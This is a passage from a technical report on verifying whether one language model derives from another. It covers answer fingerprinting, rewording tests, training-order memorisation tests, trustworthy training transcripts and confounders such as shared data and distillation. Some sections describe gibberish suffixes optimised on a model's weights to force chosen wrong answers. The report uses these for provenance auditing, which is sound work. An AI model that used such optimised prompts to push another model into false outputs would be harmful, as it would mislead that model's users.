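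The official could instead use A as the background model, together with any siblings that A's developer trained without job B. The filters would then tend to select mistakes that B acquired during its own job. If C repeated far more of these mistakes than the known siblings did, that would support descent through job B, or at least some transfer from B. Zhang and colleagues did not test this version. If job B involved only light training, B might have too few distinctive new mistakes to fill a set of 40.

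### Prompts optimised on the source's weights

An investigator can construct prompts that produce unusual answers instead of searching existing questions for them. The investigator usually adds a *suffix*, a string of tokens that may look like gibberish, and adjusts it to push the source toward a chosen answer. At each step, software uses the source's weights to estimate which token substitutions would help, tries some of them and keeps the best. The investigator then sends the finished prompts to the suspect.

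*Reading Between the Lines* calls this *targeted* fingerprinting, unlike *untargeted* methods, which send the same selected queries to different models and compare the answers. Among the targeted methods, TRAP uses optimised prompts to identify a particular model, and ProFLingo tests whether models derived from the source still give the chosen responses.

LLMPrint tunes each suffix to make the source more likely to output one word of a pair than the other. For a pair such as "river" and "table", the investigator asks many times for a one-token answer, rather than a complete response, and records which word comes up more often. The score is the share of pairs for which the same word is more common in the source's and the suspect's answers.

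With only two possible preferences, an unrelated model might match the source's about half the time by chance. Even if every derived model kept the source's preference, one match would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2. The investigator therefore needs many pairs, and they add evidence only to the extent that they are independent.

On Stemma's benchmark, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance, and detected 7.1 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This was not a fair test of the full method, because Zhang and colleagues used 100 word pairs and 200 optimisation steps for each, instead of the original 300 pairs and 1,000 steps. They estimated that the original settings would take more than 240 days of GPU time for all their experiments. Even the reduced version required 10,000 one-token answers from each suspect.

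The result may also reflect a weakness in the approach. A suffix optimised on one set of weights may stop working when further training changes them, so a lineage test that relies on it could miss derived models. Stemma addresses the same risk with ordinary questions by favouring those with large margins.

### Responses to small rewordings

Two unrelated models may give similar answers to a question yet react differently when someone changes a few words. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, tries to measure that reaction. Its rationale comes from a simplified unit of a neural network,

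$$Y=f(WX+K),$$

where $X$ is the input, $W$ a weight, $K$ a constant and $f$ a curved function that can compress information about $W$. The slope $dY/dX$ contains $W$ as a direct factor. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, observing the slope gives at least four times as much *Fisher information* about $W$ as observing $Y$. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown quantity.

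The theorem covers one such unit with a normally distributed input, not a language model with billions of weights. An investigator with only text can't observe the slope either, so ZeroPrint estimates something similar. It replaces a few words in a prompt with words of similar meaning and uses a separate program, a *text encoder*, to turn prompts and responses into lists of numbers. It then fits a matrix $J$ for which

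$$\Delta(\text{response})\approx J\,\Delta(\text{prompt}).$$

The matrix summarises how changes in the prompt affect the response. The investigator calculates one for each model and measures the correlation between them.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare the changes more directly. They take four programming prompts and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They sample ten responses to every original and altered prompt, or 200 per model, and average the encoded responses to each prompt. They then subtract the original prompt's average from each altered version's average and scale the difference to length 1, which gives the direction of the change.

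The source's 16 changes are $r_1^S,\dots,r_{16}^S$ and the suspect's are $r_1^T,\dots,r_{16}^T$. SetPrint subtracts each model's average change, $\bar r^S$ or $\bar r^T$, and compares what remains:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(r_i^S-\bar r^S\big)\cdot\big(r_i^T-\bar r^T\big)$$

Without the subtraction, a suspect that reacts identically to every alteration could still seem fairly similar to the source. Suppose there are only two alterations, and they move the source's responses in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A suspect whose responses move in the same two directions, respectively, scores 0.5. If both alterations move another suspect's responses in the direction (0.71, 0.71), its average similarity to the source is 0.71 before the subtraction, but its score is 0 afterward.

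Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on LeaFBench, a benchmark for tracing the origins of language models. They used 13 source models and 149 suspects, including fine-tuned and quantised versions, the same weights with different sampling settings, and unrelated models. SetPrint was the best of the black-box methods tested that need no training on known models, with an AUC of 0.776, but it detected only 40.3 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In their own run, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.721 and detected 32 percent. REEF, a white-box method, had an AUC of 0.896 and detected 63.4 percent.

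Han and colleagues also shuffled the suspect's changes to see which comparisons mattered. Shuffling all 16 reduced the AUC to 0.494, about chance. Shuffling only among the four versions of each original prompt reduced it to 0.746. Most of the signal therefore remains when SetPrint compares how the two models react to different sets of typing errors in the same prompt. The signal seems to come largely from how the models handle each original prompt, and less from the particular alteration.

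### Classifiers trained on known models

Investigators can also train a classifier to recognise models from their answers. LLMmap sends a model eight fixed questions and uses a neural network to turn the answers into a fingerprint. The investigator then measures the distance between the suspect's fingerprint and the source's. ErrorTrace assigns a model to a family according to its pattern of errors.

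The table shows results from the two benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate.

| Method | Stemma's benchmark | LeaFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967; 87.8% | – |
| SetPrint | – | 0.776; 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617; 19.4% | 0.721; 32.0% |
| LLMmap | 0.665; 10.2% | 0.632; 25.3% |
| LLMPrint, reduced settings | 0.516; 7.1% | – |

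The table's scores for Stemma and SetPrint aren't directly comparable, because the two methods were tested on different models. ZeroPrint has a higher AUC than LLMmap on LeaFBench but a lower one on Stemma's benchmark, so even which method scores higher can depend on the choice of models and settings.

A service may refuse a fixed question, as a medical chatbot might when given a programming task. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore generates questions suited to the service and compares the service's answers with those of a pool of candidate models. It also asks the candidates to continue the service's answers and to respond to follow-up questions about them. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidates, it ranked the correct model first 80.6 percent of the time and in the top five 92.1 percent.

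Li and colleagues designed AdaptPrint to identify the model behind a service, and it can also reject a service whose model matches none of the candidates. Like the equality tests described earlier, it does not test whether one model derives from another.

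## Testing whether a model remembers the order of another's training data

The lineage tests described so far compare the suspect's answers with the source's, so the investigator needs control models to learn how often unrelated models agree. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for a trace of the random order in which the source was trained on its examples. Unrelated models can share data, abilities and mistakes, but they can match a random order only by chance. "Remembering" here means giving slightly more probability to some training examples than to others, and doesn't require the model to recite any of them.

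### Why later examples leave a stronger trace

When a model trains on a passage, the probability it gives that passage rises sharply, then gradually falls as the model trains on other text. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) reports an experiment in which his co-author Jing Huang inserted a passage into the continued training of OLMo-2 7B. The model's *loss* on the passage (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 updates, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the rest of the 200 updates.

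If every passage goes through this rise and fall, recent passages should be a little more probable than old ones. In another experiment that Potts describes, a checkpoint saved after 80,000 updates had its lowest loss on examples from update 75,000, then updates 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000, and its highest on examples from update 100,000, which it had not yet seen. A model trained on a different sequence of batches showed no such ranking. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the effect *palimpsestic memorisation*, after parchments on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing.

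In earlier work, however, the developers of the Pythia models found memorised passages spread evenly across training, although they had predicted, as *Position* (2026) recounts, that the models would be more likely to memorise later data. They counted only passages that the model reproduced word for word, and Potts thinks this criterion hid the small differences in probability.

### From a random shuffle to a p-value

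The investigator needs the source's training transcript, a list of examples $x_i$ with their positions $t_i$. The test assumes that the developer shuffled the examples, so that every assignment of positions to examples was equally likely. Formally, for any reordering $\sigma$ of the positions, the pairs $(x_i,t_i)$ and $(x_i,\sigma(t_i))$ must have the same probability distribution. If training had several phases, the assumption has to hold only within the phase being tested. A random sample of the transcript also satisfies it, so the investigator doesn't have to query billions of examples.

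The investigator obtains the suspect's log-probability for each example and calculates how strongly these values correlate with the positions. Call the result $\phi$. The next step is to shuffle the positions $m$ times and recalculate the correlation each time, giving $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\phi_j\ge\phi\}}{m+1}.$$

If the suspect is independent of the source's training run, the real order is just another random order with respect to the suspect's probabilities. The real correlation is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ correlations, so it lands in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time. This holds regardless of the content of the training data or the suspect's training method.

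But the test does depend on the shuffle. If a developer put all the mathematics at the end of training and the investigator treated the whole run as shuffled, any model that was good at mathematics would look like a descendant. To avoid this, the investigator would have to shuffle positions only within each block that the developer had randomised.

### A five-example case

The correlation that Kuditipudi and colleagues use is Spearman's, which compares ranks instead of raw values. Without ties it is

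$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an example's two ranks and $n$ is the number of examples. The table gives invented log-probabilities for five passages.

| Position in training | Suspect | Reference model | Suspect minus reference | Rank of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −3.8 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
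| 4 | −3.0 | −3.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | −2.4 | −2.9 | 0.5 | 5 |

The suspect's own log-probabilities, ranked from lowest to highest, have ranks 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The squared rank differences add up to 22, so $\rho=1-132/120=-0.1$, which shows no sign of the training order. Some passages are much easier to predict than others, whenever a model saw them, which hides any effect of training order. A *reference model*, which must be independent of the source's training order, shows how predictable each passage is. When its log-probabilities are subtracted from the suspect's, only passages 2 and 3 are out of order. The squared differences then add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.9.

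Five passages can appear in 120 orders. One gives a correlation of 1, and the four that swap two neighbouring passages give 0.9, so a correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of 5/120, or about 0.042.

The choice of reference model strongly affects the result. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model against its own training order with 20 million tokens of queries, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference. It fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to $8\times10^{-20}$ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

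For large samples there is no need to run the shuffles, because

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

closely follows a known distribution when the models are independent. The real correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. Since $t$ is roughly $\rho\sqrt n$, a p-value of $10^{-8}$ takes about 3,100 examples if the correlation is 0.1, but 31 million if it is 0.001. A minute p-value therefore says little about how large the trace is. It mostly reflects how many examples the investigator could afford.

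### Results on known derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 public models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 29 from the Pythia family and 12 from OLMo. Other developers had made most of them by supervised fine-tuning, preference training or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. The queries were 64-token passages, 100,000 for each Pythia model and at least a million for each OLMo model.

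The abstract reports p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven larger values. Three are for OLMo models and fall between $10^{-7}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, which is still strong evidence. The other four are for Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size listed among the failures. Their lowest p-values were 0.000005, 0.027, 0.33 and 0.64. The 0.027 is the lowest of three tests on the same model, so correcting for the three tests raises it to about 0.08.

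In the three clear failures, further training had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text. The loss had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the probability of a typical token had fallen from about 5 percent to around 1 percent or less. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a model escapes detection only if it loses a lot of quality. That seems a little too strong, because a chatbot can get worse at predicting web pages and still be good at its job. Model size may also matter. One of the failures had trained on an instruction collection called Tulu, but a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on a Tulu collection had a p-value of about $5\times10^{-27}$.

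False alarms were as rare as the theory predicts. Six models that had trained on neither of Pythia's two data orders all had p-values above 0.1. In 55 comparisons between Pythia derivatives and a data order that their base model had not seen, the lowest p-value was 0.014, about what chance would produce in that many tests.

#### A mislabelled model

The test also revealed an error in a widely used research model. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, published two versions of each model size, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy with duplicate documents removed. Pythia-2.8b-deduped should have followed the order of the deduplicated copy. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for that order and about $10^{-60}$ for the order of the original Pile.

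*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an independent check that restarted training from the model's initial checkpoint on each dataset and compared the resulting weights with the published ones. Training on the original Pile produced the closer weights in every comparison, though by small margins, while a 70-million-parameter control gave the result expected from its label. The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive". The author also found that files published as the standard pythia-2.8b were corrupt, and that some were nearly identical to the final deduplicated model. The two models' similar p-values against the original order may therefore come partly from testing almost the same weights twice.

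For an official, this is the most encouraging result in the paper. The test detected an error in the documentation without any prior information about it, and a second method that used the weights gave the same result.

### Detection after long further training

Experiments on continued pretraining are a better guide to split training jobs than lightly fine-tuned models are.

| Model | Further training after the tested phase | Queries | p-value |
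|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 70,000 updates, as many as before | 2.6 million tokens | $2\times10^{-66}$ |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | below $10^{-10}$ |
| OLMo-1.7 7B | 2,300 billion tokens | 256 million tokens | below $10^{-4}$ |

The researchers tested final OLMo checkpoints against the order of the first pass through the data, although the models had since trained on reshuffled data. The trace of that order faded but remained detectable. If the two p-values were exactly at the limits in the table, the correlations would be about 0.006 and 0.002. With four million 64-token passages, even the weaker correlation can be distinguished from chance. A 6.9-billion-parameter model processes a million of these passages in about 75 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so an investigator who has the weights can run all four million in about five hours.

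The Pythia result is close to the earlier A/B/C example, in which jobs B and C are the same size. The effect was weaker in Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also found that larger models memorise recent data more clearly. Both results suggest that the test should work better on frontier models than on these small ones, but neither study included a test at that scale.

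In all three cases, the earlier and later training had the same developer, method and kind of data. Later training on computer code with large-scale reinforcement learning, as in Composer 2, might erase more or less of the trace. At least three of the 41 derivatives had gone through reinforcement learning, and their p-values ranged from about $10^{-95}$ to $10^{-14}$. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the experiments included a training run comparable to Cursor's.

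### Working from written answers

If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the investigator can estimate them by repeatedly sending the first 16 tokens of a training passage and collecting one token in reply each time. The share of replies that match the passage's real next token is the estimate of that token's probability. The estimates can be crude because the test uses only their ranks.

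On OLMo-7B, with 3 million passages, a single reply per passage gave a p-value of $1.6\times10^{-4}$. Four replies gave $5.6\times10^{-7}$ and sixteen gave $6.4\times10^{-6}$, so the extra twelve didn't help, even though they brought the estimated ranking closer to the true one. This experiment was an easy case because the suspect was OLMo-7B itself, tested on its own training order, and because it was a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A chat service may instead answer the fragment or ask what the user meant.

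Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a commercial service would cost $179.20 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. They assume 8 million passages of eight tokens each, which they say is typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. Each passage takes seven requests, with the context growing from one token to seven, and each request returns one token. The test therefore uses 224 million input tokens at $0.40 per million and 56 million output tokens at $1.60 per million, so input and output cost $89.60 each.

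The number of requests is a bigger obstacle than the price. Seven requests for each of 8 million passages comes to 56 million, which would take six and a half days at 100 requests a second. The operator would surely notice. That would be awkward for a company testing a rival in secret, but an official with the power to run an evaluation could load the model on the developer's own machines.

### Working from text the suspect has already written

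Both methods for passively collected text measure how the suspect model's text relates to the training data, rather than the probability the model assigns to that data.

In the overlap method, the investigator indexes the sequences of up to eight tokens in each training batch, counts how many of them appear in the suspect's text, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. If a model tends to repeat phrases from late in its training, its text will overlap more with later batches.

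The test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues say it takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their median p-value for an unaltered Pythia model was still 0.30 with 640,000 tokens. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After another 10,000 training updates, it was 0.044 even with 19.2 million tokens. The test also loses power when the suspect model generates text at a low temperature, probably because the text is less varied.

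The retraining method needs far less text and far more computing. The investigator goes back to a late checkpoint of the source and repeats the end of training several times, each time with the data in a new random order. If the suspect's text is unusually probable under the original source compared with these reshuffled copies, it probably came from the source or a derivative. The score is

$$z=\frac{\ell_0-\bar\ell}{s},$$

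where $\ell_0$ is the text's log-likelihood under the original source, and $\bar\ell$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation under the copies. Because running many copies would be expensive, the researchers convert $z$ to an approximate p-value by assuming a normal distribution.

In experiments with tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2 percent of training gave p-values below 0.001 from only 320 tokens of text. With OLMo 2 7B and 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.001, but the middle half ranged from one in a million to 0.06. That test used only two reshuffled copies, too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably.

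Further training again weakens the test. In the small-model experiments, the method lost power once the suspect had been fine-tuned on 1 percent as many documents as the source saw in pretraining, even with 32,000 tokens of text. A model that has gone through a whole later training job has seen far more than that. Passive text could show that an account is using a lightly modified copy of a known model, but it helps little with split training jobs.

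### What a rejection does not prove

A low p-value rejects the hypothesis that the suspect is independent of the source's training run, but does not by itself prove that anyone copied weights.

EleutherAI's Pythia models come in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, according to *pythia 12b deduped v0*, the description published with one of the models. A test against the shared order of the original Pile gave a p-value of about $10^{-23}$ for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and about $10^{-184}$ for the 12-billion-parameter model. Both results are correct, since neither model is independent of that order. But EleutherAI trained the two separately, and neither derives from the other. A company that reuses its data pipeline and random seed could produce the same pattern across unrelated training runs.

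Distillation probably doesn't explain a positive result unless it was done on a huge scale. Potts says that the lead researchers ran pilot experiments on models trained on the source's outputs and found a signal only with "truly massive distillation sets", possibly as large as the source's own training data. He gives no numbers, so an official couldn't rely on this to reject a developer's claim to have distilled on that scale.

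### Testing for one particular job

Could the order of job B's data show that model C went through job B? Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test separately declared jobs, so what follows is an inference from their results.

Suppose the developer shuffled B's data after finishing A. Then A can't depend on that shuffle, and neither can a sibling that started from A and never received anything from B, even if it trained on the same documents in another order. The common ancestor, which makes similarity scores hard to interpret, therefore doesn't confound this test, and the official doesn't need siblings as controls. A would make a good reference model, because it belongs to the same family and is independent of B's shuffle.

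Unlike a similarity score, the test could also show which model derives from the other. If B had started from C, C would have been complete before B's training began and would show no trace of B's order. The official can test C for traces of B's order and B for traces of C's order. A positive result in only the first test would indicate that information passed from B to C.

Before drawing that conclusion, the official would have to rule out a shared shuffle. With both transcripts, they can easily check whether the examples that appear in both jobs have correlated positions. If so, the official can restrict the test to examples that only job B used.

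The closest published evidence comes from Pythia's deduplicated models, which went through their data once and then partly again in a new random order, a little like two separate jobs. Of 16 models derived from this branch, 13 had p-values below 0.001 when tested against the order of the second pass alone. One 6.9-billion-parameter model had a p-value of about $10^{-129}$ against the first pass and 0.58 against the second. Later training may have hidden the trace of the second pass, or the developer may have started from an earlier checkpoint. The p-value can't distinguish between these explanations, and an official examining model C could face the same ambiguity.

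A short job would be harder to detect because it has fewer examples. Developers also often lower the learning rate (the size of each update) as a job ends, and Choi and colleagues found weaker memorisation in this phase of training. This is a problem in the earlier example, where the official needs evidence about the last third of job B.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets in sequence. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations could tell early material from late with about 90 percent accuracy. But this trace of the order did not seem to come from simple differences in loss or confidence, and a black-box test can use only the model's probabilities. A negative result for a short fine-tuning job would therefore be weak evidence that C had skipped it.

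### Getting a transcript that an official can trust

Testing B against its own supposed order can expose a scrambled transcript, but a better solution is to fix the order before training starts.

Choi and colleagues propose deriving the shuffle from the data. A *hash function* turns any file into a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. The developer hashes every example $d_1,\dots,d_a$, joins the codes together with a number $r$ of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a random seed:

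$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ r\big)$$

A public program turns the seed into the training order. An official who has only the hashes can recompute the order, and changing a single example would produce a completely different order. The scheme also provides the random shuffle that the lineage test assumes. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance.

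Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer who joins checkpoints from two different training runs and presents them as a single run. They could detect this fraud in a small GPT-2 model because the checkpoints after the join showed no memory of the data from before it. An official could use the same check on a declared history in which C follows directly from A. With 1 percent of the data, their checks used about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, but they require the intermediate checkpoints as well as the transcript.

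Disclosing only part of the transcript would protect some of the developer's confidential data, but it limits the sample. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 takes about 95,000 disclosed examples if the correlation is 0.01, and about 9.5 million if the correlation is 0.001. The official should choose the subset, since a developer who already knew C's probabilities could pick examples that show no trend.

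Cryptography may eventually reduce what developers have to show. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the developer commit to the data in advance and either use a batch order that the verifier can recompute, or keep the order hidden and prove that each batch came from the committed data. The lineage test would need the order itself, so it could directly use only the first option. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer's software signs a record of every update, and a random few updates are replayed to catch false entries. This slowed training by at most 19 percent on a model with 2 billion parameters.

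Liu and Sharma also point out that a model can show the right memory of all the declared data and still have trained on something else, even if the developer is honest about the data it declares. If a developer discloses jobs A and C but not B, the official may find the orders of both disclosed jobs in C but have no transcript to test for B's.

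## Ruling out resemblance that does not come from descent

An investigator without a trustworthy transcript has to rely on similarity between answers, but two models can answer alike without either deriving from the other. They may share training data, an ancestor, a developer's methods or a specialised subject, or one may have trained on the other's answers. The investigator needs a different check for each of these explanations.

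### Shared training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues built a counterexample to the next-token test from pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped. EleutherAI trained the two models separately, the second on the deduplicated copy of the Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues gave passages from the Pile to both models, two fine-tuned versions of pythia-1.4b and the ten control models from Bench-A, and measured how often each of the other models chose the same next token as pythia-1.4b.

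| Model | Relation to pythia-1.4b | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Fine-tuned from it | 82.1% |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | Trained separately | 79.8% |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Fine-tuned from it | 77.1% |
| Phi-2, the closest control | Unrelated | 64.5% |
| Average of the ten controls | Unrelated | 58.4% |

They report a p-value of $9.6\times10^{-6}$ for the two Pythia models, so an investigator who trusted the test would have accused EleutherAI of deriving one from the other.

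That figure does not seem to come from the z-test that Nikolić and colleagues use, which compares two agreement rates over a sample of prompts. It matches a calculation based on how much the ten controls differ from one another. Their agreement rates have a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, so

$$z=\frac{79.8-58.4}{4.8}\approx4.4,$$

and a normal distribution puts about one value in 100,000 that far from its average in either direction. The original test would have been even more confident. With 1,000 prompts, the gap between pythia-1.4b-deduped and Phi-2 gives a $z$ of 7.6 and a p-value of about $10^{-14}$.

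Both calculations correctly reject their null hypotheses. Pythia-1.4b-deduped agrees with pythia-1.4b more than the controls do, and it differs from the controls because none of them had training data so similar to pythia-1.4b's. Descent is therefore not the only possible explanation for the difference.

Ten controls are also too few to support odds of one in 100,000. If pythia-1.4b-deduped were the same kind of model as the controls, it would still have a one in 11 chance, or about 0.09, of ranking first. The difference between the two figures, a factor of nearly 10,000, comes from assuming that agreement rates follow a bell curve far beyond the range the researchers observed.

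Better controls would probably have prevented the error. Other sizes of Pythia, or another model trained on the Pile, such as RWKV-4-Pile, would show how much agreement the data alone produces. If one of them matched pythia-1.4b on 78 percent of 1,000 prompts, the lead of pythia-1.4b-deduped would shrink to 1.8 points and the p-value would rise to about 0.17, so the investigator would not declare derivation. With 10,000 prompts, though, the same lead would be significant, so the investigator would also need to set a minimum lead.

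No fixed threshold works, because one low enough to catch the true fine-tune that scored 77.1 percent would also flag pythia-1.4b-deduped. This is less of a problem for the test of Nikolić and colleagues, which has no fixed threshold and compares several models' agreement with one suspect. If the fine-tune is the suspect, the result depends on whether it agrees with pythia-1.4b more than with pythia-1.4b-deduped, which Kuditipudi and colleagues did not measure.

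Controls like these exist because the Pile is public. Outsiders rarely have a model trained on the same data as a commercial one, so they need evidence that shared data can't produce. The training-order test gives the right answer for all three Pythia models. The p-value against the order of pythia-1.4b's training data is 0.96 for pythia-1.4b-deduped and about $7\times10^{-9}$ for the fine-tune that scored 77.1 percent.

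An official who can obtain both sets of weights can test for descent more directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. Under assumptions about the architecture and training, the p-values are exact whatever data the models were trained on. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every pair that was not independent. They can also identify individual shared parts, such as layers common to Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B.

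### A common ancestor

Two models with the same ancestor can both test positive, even when the test rules out shared data as the cause. One developer fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B on the Tulu instruction collection, and another fine-tuned it on conversations meant to teach helpfulness. Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of the base model's training order in both, with p-values of about $5\times10^{-27}$ and $5\times10^{-125}$. Each result correctly links a model to Pythia 6.9B, but neither is evidence that one fine-tune came from the other.

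As in the dispute over jobs B and C, a test can distinguish a parent from a sibling only by using something that arose after the branches split, such as B's new mistakes or its training order.

Undisclosed ancestors can also make a control invalid. Nikolić and colleagues include Llama 3.2-3B among their suggested general-purpose controls, but Meta made it by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, a link that *Independence Tests for Language Models* examines. Llama 3.2-3B would therefore not be a valid control in a case about a descendant of Llama 3.1-8B.

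### The same developer's recipe

A company often trains several models separately but with similar data, software and methods, so they can resemble each other even if none derives from another. *ConSCompF* (2025), which compares models' written answers, places Mistral close to its fine-tuned descendant OpenHermes 2.5. But it also pairs Llama 2-7B with Llama 2-13B, two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and two sizes of Gemma 2, and attributes these pairings to shared training data. In *PhyloLM* (2024), which draws family trees from models' outputs, the first Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters look more alike than their instruction-tuned versions do. Mistral's commercial small and large models also look alike, "probably" because they had the same training set. Outsiders can't check that explanation because Mistral did not publish the data.

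The choice of probes affects how much a shared training recipe matters. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an optimised string of 32 tokens before a simple question to make the source model give a chosen wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. It builds the string from word fragments and excludes the target word, so that the string's meaning doesn't lead unrelated models to the same answer. It then counts how many of 50 such questions the suspect model answers with the chosen wrong answer.

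With strings optimised on Llama-2-7b, eight fine-tuned descendants gave the target answer 18 to 58 percent of the time, and unrelated models at most 4 percent. Llama-2-13b, which Meta trained separately, gave it 10 percent of the time. With an existing optimisation method that did not restrict the string's wording, Llama-2-13b scored 34 percent, higher than three of the eight descendants. An investigator worried about a shared training recipe should therefore prefer probes whose wording gives no hint of the answer, and use the developer's other models as controls.

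#### Are Mistral v0.1 and v0.2 independent?

One result in the same study looks like a false positive. With strings optimised on Mistral-7B-v0.1, eight models fine-tuned from it scored 14 to 32 percent and unrelated models scored at most 4 percent, but Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 70 percent. Jin and colleagues say v0.2 is not a fine-tune of v0.1 and suggest that similar training, structure or data explains the score. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite the result as an example of two independent models appearing related. Neither paper gives a source for the claim that the two models are independent.

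Mistral's own documents don't establish it either. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) calls v0.2 "An update to our first open model with better context." The model card for the instruction-tuned version, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, lists three changes from v0.1:

- a context window of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000
- a new value for a constant used to encode each token's position
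- no sliding window, which had limited how far back each layer could look

A developer can make all three changes to an existing model and then train it further. The card is also inconsistent. It first describes the instruction-tuned model as a fine-tune of v0.2, then as "based on Mistral-7B-v0.1". In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was this model based of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from the start?*, a user points out that the description originally named v0.1 as the base and that the weights did not change when the description did. Another user guesses that Mistral had copied an old description and forgotten to update it.

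The technical evidence favours descent. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the internal activations of the instruction-tuned v0.1. Its AUC was 0.978 on that model and 0.973 on the instruction-tuned v0.2, without retraining. A classifier fitted to one model should fail on another that started from different random weights, because such models usually encode information in different internal directions. However, Shire and Kim were not studying ancestry and tested only successive versions of models, so they had no pair known to be independent for comparison.

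The 70 percent score fits descent better than a shared recipe. Llama-2-13b shares a recipe with Llama-2-7b but scored only 10 percent, although it also differs in size. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 800 examples, its score fell from 96 to 62 percent, so 70 percent is about what a modestly altered descendant might get. So v0.2 probably continued from v0.1, and the test was probably right. Both models are public, so anyone could check by comparing their weights.

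Jin and colleagues argue that such cases don't matter for their purpose, because only the owner of a model could train another one so similar. That is reasonable for a company looking for stolen copies. But in a compliance case, the owner is under investigation, and an official would need to know whether v0.2 continued from v0.1.

### The same specialised subject

Nikolić and colleagues note that two medical models may give the same diagnosis because both learned medicine. Besides using other medical models as controls, the investigator can ask questions outside medicine. A medical model built on Llama 2 will keep many of Llama 2's response patterns on those questions, while one built on another base should not.

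Jin and colleagues' results support this approach. They tested two Llama-2-7b descendants that specialise in medicine and clinical notes, Meditron-7B and Asclepius-Llama2-7B. These models gave the target wrong answers to the common-sense questions 46 and 38 percent of the time, respectively. Medical training can't explain why a model would say that the sun rises in the north. However, the comparison is incomplete because the study included no medical model built on another base.

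### Distillation

Distillation is harder to exclude because it directly trains one model to answer like another. Suppose a student $S$ trains on answers $y$ that a teacher $T$ wrote to a prompt $x$. The student's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\big[-\log S(y\mid x)\big]=H(T)+\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S).$$

The first term measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and does not depend on the student. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they are identical. With enough examples and capacity, a student could therefore become indistinguishable from its teacher on the kinds of prompts used for training, without receiving any of the teacher's weights. The formula does not require the two models to agree on other prompts, so the investigator should look for differences there.

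#### What passes from teacher to student

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. These models picked up ChatGPT's style well but gained little factual accuracy on tasks that the training data did not cover. A shared tone, answer layout or manner of refusing is therefore weak evidence of descent. Sharing obscure factual errors is better evidence if the errors concern subjects that someone distilling the model would have had no reason to ask about.

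Wadhwa and colleagues (*Who Taught You That?*, 2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlapping words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did copy their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner, an adjective and then a noun. A classifier built on such patterns may identify the right teacher without showing whose weights the student started from.

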